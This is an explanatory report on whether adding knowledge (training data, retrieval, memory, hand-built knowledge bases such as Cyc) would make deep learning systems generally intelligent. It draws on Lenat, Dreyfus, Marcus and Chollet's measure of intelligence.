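# Whether more background knowledge would move deep learning systems toward general intelligence

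## What does the question mean?

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers show a program many examples of a task, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its output improves, so the engineers don't have to write out the rules. Such systems usually do better with more background knowledge, meaning facts, concepts and context beyond the statement of the task itself. For example, a translation program gains from more text, and a medical chatbot gains from a textbook it can search. Researchers disagree about whether enough knowledge would make a system generally intelligent, meaning able to take on almost any mental task as a person can. Some have expected that it would, while others hold that more knowledge only makes a system better at the kinds of task it already does.

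### Training, weights and context

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and every connection between two units carries a number, its weight, which fixes how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training then repeats one step a very large number of times. A program feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

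new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Over time the layers come to respond to features that nobody programmed. In an image network, early layers may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

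A language model is a network of this kind that learns to predict text. Its first and largest stage of training, pretraining, runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. In shorter stages that follow, developers train the model on selected examples or reward it for correct answers. They then usually freeze the weights, so a user who corrects a chatbot's mistake does not change them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as largely static once deployed.

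The context, which is the text or other input available to the model while it answers, does vary from one use to the next. It can supply a fact or a task. If a user lists a few invented words with their meanings, the model can go on to use them correctly, although they appeared nowhere in its training. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only as long as the text remains in the context. Behrouz and colleagues compare this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and follows the present moment but forms no new lasting memories.

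### Four ways of adding knowledge

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that advises its doctors on antibiotics. A general language model's pretraining covers a lot of medicine, but it may not include the hospital's own rules. The Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo, for example, has its own treatment guide. For meningitis caused by the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*, the guide prescribes 2 grams of intravenous ampicillin every four hours for 21 days, and it lists a substitute for allergic patients.

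An engineer could build the rules in by writing the guide into the program as a table, so that "Listeria" always returns "ampicillin". The table would be a prior, which is anything a system contains about a task before it starts to learn it. It would be dependable but would cover only its own entries. Priors can also be far more abstract. The structure of an image network can make it treat a shape the same way wherever the shape appears in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn the shape again for each position. Every learner has some priors. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) restates the "no free lunch" result from learning theory, that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged evenly over every possible task. An algorithm does well on some tasks because its assumptions happen to suit them.

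The hospital could instead train the model further on the guide and on past cases that follow it. This changes the model's weights, so the assistant no longer has to look anything up. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a large-scale example, PMC-LLaMA, a general model trained further on 4.9 million biomedical articles. The drawback is that the model has to be trained again whenever the hospital revises a dose. Repeated training can also damage the model's earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A variant that needs less computation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added modules, called adapters.

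Retrieval fetches documents for a model without changing its weights. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026) did this with the São Paulo guide in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*. They cut the guide into 249 short passages and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The program converts a doctor's question in the same way and compares its vector A with each passage's vector B by the cosine of the angle between them, A·B / (|A||B|). It places the closest passages in the context of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which writes the answer. The system found the right protocol in 83% of cases, but the test used only ten simulated cases, and the team included staff of a company, Munai.

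The hospital could also skip the search and put the entire guide into the context, if it fits. However, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models still use evidence unreliably when the context grows, especially evidence from the middle of a long text. Another option is to give the assistant a memory, a store of notes that grows with use. *Memento-Skills* (2026) presents a system that fetches a relevant skill from its store for a new task, carries it out with a language model, and rewrites the stored version based on the result. The store improves while the model's weights stay fixed.

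These methods overlap, since retrieval is a way of choosing what goes into the context, and a long memory needs retrieval too. Some notation from Song and colleagues helps to keep them apart. They write a model as a function M that turns an input x into an output y by means of its weights θ:

y = M(x; θ)

Further training changes the weights θ. Retrieval leaves θ unchanged and adds to the input, so that y = M(x, R(x, K); θ), where K is the external knowledge store and R is the search. A long context adds to the input without a search, and structural priors are built into M itself. Rewording a question may also improve the answer, but it adds no facts and relies on what the weights already contain.

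### Narrow and general systems

Each of these methods can give the hospital a better-informed assistant. Whether the assistant also becomes more general depends on what "general" means.

Narrow AI performs well only on the tasks, or kinds of task, that its developers built or trained it to do. Many celebrated systems of the 2010s were narrow. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. But Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the system could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters, and that players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

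Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that would match people across the range of cognitive tasks, including tasks new to it. More precise definitions differ. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether an AGI must be able to do many things or be able to learn them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leans toward breadth of performance, requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored over ten abilities. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Some definitions combine performance and learning. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues grades systems by their performance relative to people but also expects a general system to learn new skills.

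The answer depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means performing well on a long list of tasks, accumulating knowledge might in principle achieve it, one task at a time. Critics consider this the main fault of breadth definitions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) observes that a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting such a definition and still miss whatever the definition was meant to capture. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party claiming success chooses the set. If AGI means learning efficiently, more knowledge helps only if it makes new things easier to learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also points out that, under this second kind of definition, it is unclear whether picking up a task from a prompt should count as learning.

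Goldfeder and colleagues object to the term "general intelligence" because they think humans are not general either. They argue that evolution fitted people to a small range of tasks, and that even the best human chess player loses to readily available software. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This report compares systems with the human range of abilities, however wide that turns out to be, so little here depends on who is right.

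The old word "narrow" does not fit language models well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes them as general-purpose AI because leading systems write software, converse in many languages and pass licensing exams in law and medicine. It also calls their abilities "jagged" because, on evidence up to December 2025, the same systems failed at some basic tasks and had trouble with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. OpenAI has since suggested that its Astra model of September 2026 is AGI or close to it. That month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language models were general from the start. On this view, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that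 a truly intelligent system would read far less than these models do and learn much better from it.

The question has shifted since the 2010s. Almost everyone accepts that a chess program trained on more chess games would still only play chess. It is still unclear what separates a broad language model, already trained on much of the internet, from general intelligence, and whether more knowledge would close that gap.

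### Crystallized and fluid ability

Psychologists call the two things at issue crystallized ability and fluid ability. In a theory Raymond Cattell set out in 1971, crystallized ability is acquired knowledge and skill, such as reading and writing, and fluid ability is the capacity to solve problems that acquired knowledge does not cover. A doctor who recalls the ampicillin dose for *Listeria* uses crystallized ability. If her patient has a combination of infection, allergy and kidney failure that is not in her guide, she needs fluid ability to work out what to do. She also uses her medical knowledge, since hard problems commonly call for both abilities.

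People's scores on different kinds of mental tests correlate, so a person who knows a lot is likely to reason well too. That correlation may not hold for a machine that acquired its knowledge differently, so Hendrycks and colleagues score general knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning as separate abilities.

### Useful, necessary, sufficient

"AI needs more knowledge" can express three different claims. The weakest is that knowledge is useful, and there is plenty of evidence for it. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. An automated judge found invented content in 42% of the answers without the passages and in 4% with them. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale.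 Most of that rise came from the weaker models, perhaps because the stronger ones had already learned more of the relevant medicine in training.

A stronger claim is that knowledge is necessary. This is plainly true for the hospital's rules, because the guide could have specified a different length of treatment, and reasoning alone would not reveal which one was chosen. For general intelligence as a whole, the no-free-lunch result suggests that a learner needs at least some assumptions that fit its world. Bach's complaint about quantity is compatible with this.

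The claim in dispute is that enough knowledge, with nothing else changed, would make a system generally intelligent. Evidence that knowledge is useful does not show that it is sufficient. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 on Swedish medical questions from 52.15% to 65.57%. The researchers knew what sort of questions the test contained and could add text tailored to them, and they caution that the gain does not show any improvement in medical understanding. A single failure by a well-informed model on something new also settles little, because someone who believes knowledge is sufficient can always reply that the model did not yet know enough. A better test is whether performance on unfamiliar problems improves as knowledge grows.

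"By itself" means that the learning method stays the same and only the knowledge grows. The method is how a system turns experience into competence: what training rewards, how the weights change in response, and whether they keep changing after deployment. More text, better documents and more built-in facts all count as knowledge. Reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out intermediate steps, changes the method. So would continual learning, in which a deployed model retains what it learns from new experience without losing what it knew before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation during use. Such gains are weak evidence that knowledge alone produced the improvement.

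The boundary is slightly blurred, because reasoning training also gives a model practice on many additional problems, and developers who add data often enlarge the network at the same time. The definition also leaves the answer open, since an unchanged method, given enough varied data, might still produce a network that handles new cases differently.

Moving toward general intelligence would be a qualitative change, which can be described using Chollet's degrees of generalization. Generalization here means success on cases that differ from those a system was prepared for. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs, after training on many labeled ones, shows local generalization, because the cases are new but the task is familiar. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalization, because its designers could not have foreseen every kitchen.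 Systems at the far end handle entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to anything they have encountered. A longer guide lets the hospital's assistant answer more questions of the kind it already answers. A qualitative change would be success on kinds of task that no similar data had prepared it for, such as working out a defensible treatment for an infection unlike any in its records.

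Chollet insists that general intelligence is a spectrum, so there may be no single moment when a system becomes generally intelligent. The change is also difficult to observe, because he counts a case as fully new only if neither the system nor its developers have met it before. When a model has been trained on a large part of the internet, outsiders can seldom be sure that either condition holds.

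## Why was general intelligence expected to follow from enough knowledge?

The expectation is older than deep learning. In the 1980s the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. The American computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a general lesson from these programs in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which they first presented in 1987 and published in a longer version in 1991.

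### The knowledge principle

The knowledge principle states that a program performs a hard task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", and less because of clever general methods of reasoning. Its best example is Dendral, a Stanford program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, geometry alone allows 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms cut these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading one kind of measurement, the mass spectrum, left 1,284,792, and basic chemistry left 1,074,648. When the developers added rules for a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, only one candidate remained, so the program had almost no need to search.

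However, expert systems failed badly outside their specialties. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin disease program that decides a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. People fail more gradually, because an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on what she knows about leaks in water pipes, and finally on shaking it. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed the breadth hypothesis, that coping with the unexpected often takes very general knowledge to fall back on and knowledge of distant subjects from which to draw analogies. On this account, much of what psychologists call fluid ability is crystallized ability that covers enough subjects.

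Their further hypothesis, "Knowledge is All There Is", comes close to the claim that knowledge is sufficient for intelligence. They proposed that intelligence does not need a sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover. They argued that deduction, induction and analogy were already well enough understood, and that a strategy for choosing among them is itself a piece of knowledge that a simple program can apply. This last step makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because if a critic objects that a system lacks some method of reasoning, a defender can reply that the method is one more piece of knowledge to add. The hypothesis has definite content only if the methods stay fixed while the facts grow.

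Lenat wanted more facts partly because of his experience with AM, a program that started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. It produced many surprising results, then stopped finding new ones. He blamed its small initial store of knowledge, because a learner that knows little has little to connect new things to. He and Feigenbaum proposed that people first enter a broad base of common sense by hand. They expected that the system would eventually know enough to learn faster by reading than from manual entry, and that it would do its own research once it reached the limits of human knowledge.

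They expected the first stage to take a decade and about 200 person-years of work, and to cost $50 million. It would need fewer than a million frames, which are structured entries that each describe one concept. One estimate came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. Another assumed that a person forms four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or 800,000 over 200,000 hours. A second decade, spent mostly on reading, would then bring the system to human breadth and depth. They claimed overwhelming evidence for the knowledge principle but only a moderate basis for this three-stage plan.

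### What Cyc built

Lenat had already started on the first stage. He launched the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later continued it at a company, Cycorp. In a 1994 WIRED interview, *CYC-O*, he recalled noticing in about 1983 that a lack of common sense was holding back nearly every branch of AI.

Encyclopedias leave common sense out, because their readers already have it. Cyc's staff therefore went through texts looking for what each writer had taken for granted. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that the horse is wet. If "roof" replaces "head", the barn is wet. From this pair a Cyc employee would extract the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs, generalize the first to "animals have heads", and add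 that a thing with a head normally has only one. The employee then wrote each fact in formal logic. "People love their children", for instance, becomes:

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

A program can chain together statements such as "every person who has a child loves that child." Suppose a man sees his daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether he is smiling. A daughter is a child, people love their children, and a first step is an important achievement. An achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile, so he is probably smiling. The conclusion is only probable because most of the premises have exceptions, but the program can show every step that led to it.

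Good generalizations greatly reduced the number of rules that Cyc's staff had to type in. Cyc would have needed around 100 million separate rules to know that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls within the other.

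Even so, the project took far more work than planned. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms after 100 person-years of work. By 2023 the knowledge base held tens of millions of assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years to build, ten times the forecast. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the cost at $200 million.

Cyc did work in some respects. Lenat and Marcus report that it often produced arguments a hundred steps long within seconds. It also found paying customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc learned from an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, inferred that they knew each other, and flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Ordinary software misses this sort of obvious step.

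But the second stage never took over from the first. In 2023 Cycorp's staff were still checking each axiom by hand before adding it, and Liu concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting did not come. Researchers elsewhere made little use of the system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because Cyc was closed to outsiders. The secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude from the failure, because Cycorp never published data showing whether Cyc's performance on unfamiliar problems improved as it grew from one million assertions to thirty million. A believer in the knowledge principle can still argue that Cyc had too little knowledge, or that entering it by hand was the wrong method.

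### The replies of Smith and Dreyfus

Some critics had argued from the start that the difficulty did not lie in the amount of knowledge. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in a 1991 essay, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He complained that they moved straight from sweeping hypotheses to programming details and skipped the conceptual questions in between, such as what makes a symbol inside a machine stand for anything and how its meaning depends on the circumstances of its use. For example, whether the sentence "The meeting starts in ten minutes" is true, and what anyone should do about it, depends on who is reading it, where and when. An encyclopedia can leave that to its readers, but a system meant to act for itself has to keep track of its own place in the world, and storing more sentences does not give it such a place.

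Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been making a related argument since *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and he addressed Cyc directly in the 1992 edition. He held that people make sense of everyday situations through a background of skills, bodily experience and shared customs, most of which is know-how. People stand at a comfortable distance from a stranger without consulting a rule, and would find it hard to write one that covered elevators, funerals and noisy bars. If a programmer writes a rule, the system needs another rule to recognize when the first applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that the background cannot be converted into a list of facts.

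Lenat and Feigenbaum had anticipated part of Dreyfus's criticism. They accepted that their principle might not apply to perception and movement, and planned to describe these activities in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people doing them. That answers Dreyfus only where reasoning about an activity is enough, as it may be for a program that reads newspaper stories. It is much less convincing for a robot that has to carry a tray through a crowd. His argument about rules for applying rules is harder to dismiss, because it applies to purely verbal tasks too. The problem was a practical nuisance in Cyc, whose rules had exceptions that had exceptions of their own.

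### Why a larger store is harder to use

Dreyfus's argument leads to the relevance problem, the difficulty of finding which of a system's many facts bear on a question. Suppose a program has to determine whether a traveler will reach the airport by noon, and it has only the facts that the bus leaves at eleven and the trip takes forty minutes. It combines them and answers yes. Now suppose it has a hundred facts, including the color of the bus, the price of coffee at the station, and the date of the city marathon. The marathon could change the answer, but only when combined with the fact that the runners cross the airport road today.

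A program that looks for useful combinations by trying every pair of facts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to examine when it has n facts. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 facts and 499,500 for 1,000. If the program has time for 5,000 pairs before the traveler must leave, it is certain to find the marathon's effect with 100 facts. With 1,000 facts, it can try only about 1% of the pairs and will probably miss the answer, even though every fact it needs is stored. Adding facts therefore makes the program worse unless it also gets better at choosing which pairs to try.

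Filing facts by subject helps a good deal, but it can miss relevant ones. A marathon can disrupt bus service, for example, but it would not be filed under buses. Dreyfus made the same point about betting on horses. A gambler normally looks at a horse's record and its jockey, but the result might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, and nobody could list all such possibilities in advance. Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed that closeness of subject is an imperfect guide. Their breadth hypothesis depends on this, since it values analogies from distant fields. They postponed the selection problem until they had a very large store of knowledge in which to study it.

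Each addition of knowledge made Dendral's search smaller because chemists had already selected the knowledge. Every rule they gave the program concerned molecules, so it never had to work out which facts were relevant. A general system has to work this out itself, so more knowledge can make its search larger.

Cyc eventually met the problem on a large scale. Any question could go to a general theorem prover, a program that can combine any statements in the store, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. Lenat wrote that his team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, each quick at one kind of problem. One of them stores every chain of locations in advance, so it can determine in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way.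 When Cyc was too slow on a new application, the staff asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

This is the most telling part of Cyc's history because the project's founder reported it and it concerns how the system worked. Stored knowledge alone did not keep Cyc usable; people had to keep adding new ways of using that knowledge, which Cyc did not find for itself. Lenat and Feigenbaum could call the reasoners knowledge too, but then Cyc lacked a kind of knowledge that adding facts did not produce.

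### The return of the expectation

Language models removed the bottleneck that had held Cyc back, because nobody has to tell them that horses have heads. The words "so the groom dried it with a towel" are more likely to follow the sentence about the wet head than the one about the wet roof. A model that has learned which things have heads and which have roofs will predict such continuations better, so pretraining favors weights that capture the difference. Billions of sentences shape the weights in a similar way, and the model learns a large amount of common sense that no one wrote down as a rule.

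Lenat and Feigenbaum had ruled this route out because they thought learning could not build the first large store of knowledge. They listed a neural network that was "big enough" among the field's idle wishes. They were right that a system which starts with little knowledge learns slowly, but they did not foresee that developers could make up for slow learning with enormous amounts of text, so that systems could learn by reading without people first typing in the knowledge.

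Language models also select relevant information differently from Cyc. Most use attention, which calculates how strongly each part of the context should influence the next word. *Knowledge as Invariance* (Sagel, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) describes attention as a way to extract the relevant fragment of an input. Models learn how to do this during training, so programmers don't write rules of relevance by hand. This is an advance on Cyc, although models can still overlook evidence in a long text.

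The result is a problem for Dreyfus as well as Lenat. Dreyfus said that nobody could state the background as a set of facts, and the method that finally worked did not involve doing so. But these models acquired much of that background from text, without a body or a childhood, which he would hardly have expected.

As models grew, their predictions improved steadily, and some researchers came to expect that further growth would lead to general intelligence. They often appealed to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that, over seventy years of AI, methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding. Chess programs, for example, won by massive search rather than by imitating how grandmasters think. The essay is a strong argument against Cyc's method of entering knowledge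 by hand as axioms, but it gives much less support to the idea that knowledge suffices. Sutton credits the gains to search and learning, and he wants machines that can make their own discoveries rather than just contain ours. The writing used to train language models is also a store of human knowledge, and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticized these models for learning from what people have written instead of from their own experience.

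### Marcus on prior knowledge

Others thought that deep learning had too little built-in knowledge. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018), a psychologist then at New York University, complained that researchers deliberately kept prior knowledge to a minimum. He cited a network that learned from raw images how towers of blocks fall. Its designers gave it none of Newton's laws. Marcus saw two causes. Research contests rewarded success on problems that came with all the data they required, and a network's weights hold correlations, so there is no obvious place to insert a statement such as "all men are mortal". He listed questions that any adult can answer without training, such as whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, or whether a pin pushed into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

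Much of this complaint no longer applies to language models. They easily answer questions like these, though they may have read Marcus's own examples, which have been in print for years. They can also use knowledge stated in words. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition, and gave the example of "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A current model given that definition in its context can apply it to a family it has never encountered.

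The remaining complaint is about control over what a model knows. An engineer can put Newton's laws into the context, but nothing guarantees that the output will obey them, and no one can open the weights and correct a single false belief as one could correct a line in Cyc. Sagel and colleagues distinguish between knowledge that an expert supplies to a system from outside and knowledge that the system acquires and can adapt to new situations. They discuss a network that learns to tell cows from camels by relying on green grass and sand, and so makes mistakes when the scenery changes. An expert could tell the network about the change, or researchers could look for a way to train it to ignore scenery. Language models have made great progress with both kinds of knowledge, but most of what they acquire still can't be inspected.

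The case for formally stated knowledge rests on this weakness. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but all Swedes share one king and they do not share one mother. Logic makes the difference explicit through the order of two symbols:

∃x ∀y (Swede(y) ⇒ king-of(x, y))

∀y ∃x (Swede(y) ⇒ mother-of(x, y))

The first line means that one x is king of every Swede y, and the second means that each Swede y has some mother x. A program that works from such statements can't confuse the two, and an auditor can trace its answer back to the statements it used. The proposal is for language models and systems like Cyc to check each other. As with Cyc, the drawbacks are that someone has to write and maintain the statements and that reasoning over them is slow.

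Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and broad and deep knowledge is only one of them, the last. The others include several kinds of reasoning, a grasp of what other people know, and the ability to revise a conclusion when new information arrives. They report that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet* but, when asked whether he dies during the play, said there was no way to know. Later models no longer make that mistake, but ChatGPT's failure to use a fact it had just stated shows why Marcus does not think knowledge is enough. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, his tribute to Lenat, he writes that he has spent his whole career arguing for combining neural networks and symbolic AI.

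An experiment that Marcus ran in 1997 shows what he thinks is missing. He trained small neural networks to return whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as examples. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on every odd one. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network might answer 14, or 1110. The last digit had been 0 in every example, so the network had never been trained to output a 1 there. A person would have seen the rule "repeat the input" and applied it to any number. Adding more units and layers made no difference. Training the networks beforehand on odd numbers in a different task did not help either, because what they learned about odd numbers did not carry over.

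## Why might more knowledge raise performance without making a system more general?

Anyone who tested Marcus's networks only on even numbers would have concluded that they had learned to copy. Training them on more even numbers would have made that conclusion seem better supported, but the networks would still have failed on odd numbers. Chollet based a general argument on cases like this in section II.1.1 of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

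### How developers can buy skill

In the 1970s, many researchers thought that playing chess well required the whole range of human reasoning, so a program that beat the world champion would have to be intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules its engineers had tuned for the game. It could only play chess, and in Chollet's view the project taught researchers very little about human thought.

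The mistake was to read a machine's skill as if it were a person's. A child who becomes a strong player was born knowing no chess and has played perhaps a few thousand games, so her strength is a sign that she learns well. Deep Blue's strength came from its engineers' knowledge and from fast hardware. In numbered form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task as far as they like, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data.
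2. For some learning systems, these additions leave the ability to generalize where it was.
3. On the evidence available in 2019, deep neural networks are systems of this kind.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that skill at a task is poor evidence of generality, since the skill may come from knowledge the developers supplied. The premise about deep networks is also needed for the stronger conclusion that more knowledge will make such a network more skillful without making it more general.

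Developers can raise a system's performance on a task as far as they like only if they can either describe the task exactly or produce as much data about it as they need. Treating rare diseases does not meet this condition. Video games do, because a computer can play them against itself day and night, which is how OpenAI Five got its 45,000 years of practice.

### The lookup table

Chollet describes a very simple program to show that learners of the kind in premise 2 exist. It stores situations in a table, together with the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and returns that one's response. (Programmers call this a hash table with a locality-sensitive hash function, which means that similar inputs go to the same slot.) The program learns, because each stored case improves it, and it generalizes slightly, because it can respond to inputs that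 nobody stored. But the rule for what counts as similar determines how far it generalizes, and the programmer wrote that rule in advance, so no amount of data changes it.

Suppose a driving game has two inputs, the car's position across the road and its speed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A programmer divides each scale into steps of 0.1, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 cells, and treats all situations within a cell as alike. A set of 100 stored cases, one per cell, therefore covers the whole game.

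Now suppose the game has ten inputs, including the positions of other cars and the state of the road. The table then needs ten billion (10¹⁰) cases, one for each cell. Ten thousand cases, each in a separate cell, cover 0.0001% of the possible situations. A million cover 0.01%, a hundred times as much, but each case still applies only within its own cell, which spans a tenth of the range of each input. If every test question came from the million filled cells, the table would score 100% despite having no stored response for 99.99% of possible situations.

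Suppose only two of the ten inputs affect the right response. A better learner would discover this, ignore the other eight, and need 100 cases instead of ten billion. It would then respond correctly even in situations whose ten inputs, taken together, were very unlike any case it had stored.

The table cannot make this discovery because its rule for similarity never changes, but a deep network might, since training shapes the features it uses to compare inputs. The comparison between the two is weakest here. Chollet still thought it was close, because he read the evidence of the time as showing that deep networks needed a dense sample of the situations they would face and became unreliable outside it.

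### Degrees of generalization

Chollet's full scale of generalization makes it easier to state what the table lacks. Each level depends on how much about a new case nobody could have known beforehand. The lowest level is no generalization at all, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game. It cannot encounter a new position, so it has nothing to generalize to.

Local generalization is the next level up and deals with "known unknowns", such as a new photograph of a cat or a dog. Broad generalization deals with "unknown unknowns", such as whatever the coffee-making robot finds in an unfamiliar kitchen. Chollet calls the top level extreme generalization, and the only examples he knows of are living things, especially humans.

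On this scale, the driving table stays at the local level no matter how many cases it stores. If it covered all ten billion cells, its skill would be perfect, but it would drop close to the bottom level because it would have almost nothing new to generalize to.

The scale also has to account for knowledge that developers build into a system. Deep Blue regularly faced positions it had never encountered. Its engineers had not seen those positions either, but they knew the program would play chess and gave it a method for doing so. Chollet therefore requires a fully new case to be new to the developers as well as the system. Otherwise a team could solve a problem, write the solution into a program, and credit the program with handling a problem it had never seen.

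### When skill is good evidence

Long before Chollet, the philosopher Ned Block used a version of the lookup table to challenge the Turing test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A computer passes that test if a judge cannot distinguish its conversation from a person's. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. It would pass a test of that length just by looking up replies. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent.

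A memorizing machine is possible in logic but not in practice. If there were only ten sensible choices for each word, a 100-word conversation could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far too many to store in the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms of the observable universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated the limit more rigorously from the capacity of space and time to hold and transmit information. He reports in a blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that no memorizing machine could pass a Turing test longer than a few seconds.

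Broad skill is better evidence of generality than skill at one game, which weakens the claim that skill is poor evidence. A system that handles far more situations than it could store one by one must be using patterns they share, and a language model that can converse for an hour about almost anything is certainly doing that.

Better performance is not conclusive evidence of generality, because a system can exploit regularities without being able to find new ones. In a June 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet described language models as storing templates for solutions as well as facts. One of Patel's examples was a school problem about a class of 30 students, of whom one-fifth are 12, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. The task is to find how many are some other age. A model may have a template that multiplies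 the total by each fraction, adds the results and subtracts the sum from the total. Here it gives 30 − (6 + 10 + 3) = 11. The same template works for any class size and any fractions, so one stored item covers an unlimited number of questions.

Chollet accepted this as reasoning in a weak sense. In the stronger sense, reasoning means building a new procedure from pieces of known ones. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that models of the time could handle shifts of three or five, because examples with those numbers are common online, but failed with nine. A system that had worked out the general procedure would find nine no harder than three. Such claims can become outdated when a new model is released, so they support the premise about deep networks only for the models he was describing.

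### A formula for intelligence

If skill can mislead, a measure of intelligence has to correct for how the system got it. Chollet's section II.2 proposes a formula for doing so. A system goes through a course of training for a task, which he calls a curriculum, and produces a program for doing the task. The examiner then scores that program on new situations. In outline, each task contributes:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

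A system therefore scores well if it becomes skilled at something that its training did not spell out, after starting with little relevant information and receiving little more. With the remaining terms, the formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill the system must reach, and w is the importance the examiner gives the task. The sum Σ runs over the curricula C that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C). The scope is the set of tasks in the average, and a system may be highly intelligent over one scope but not another.

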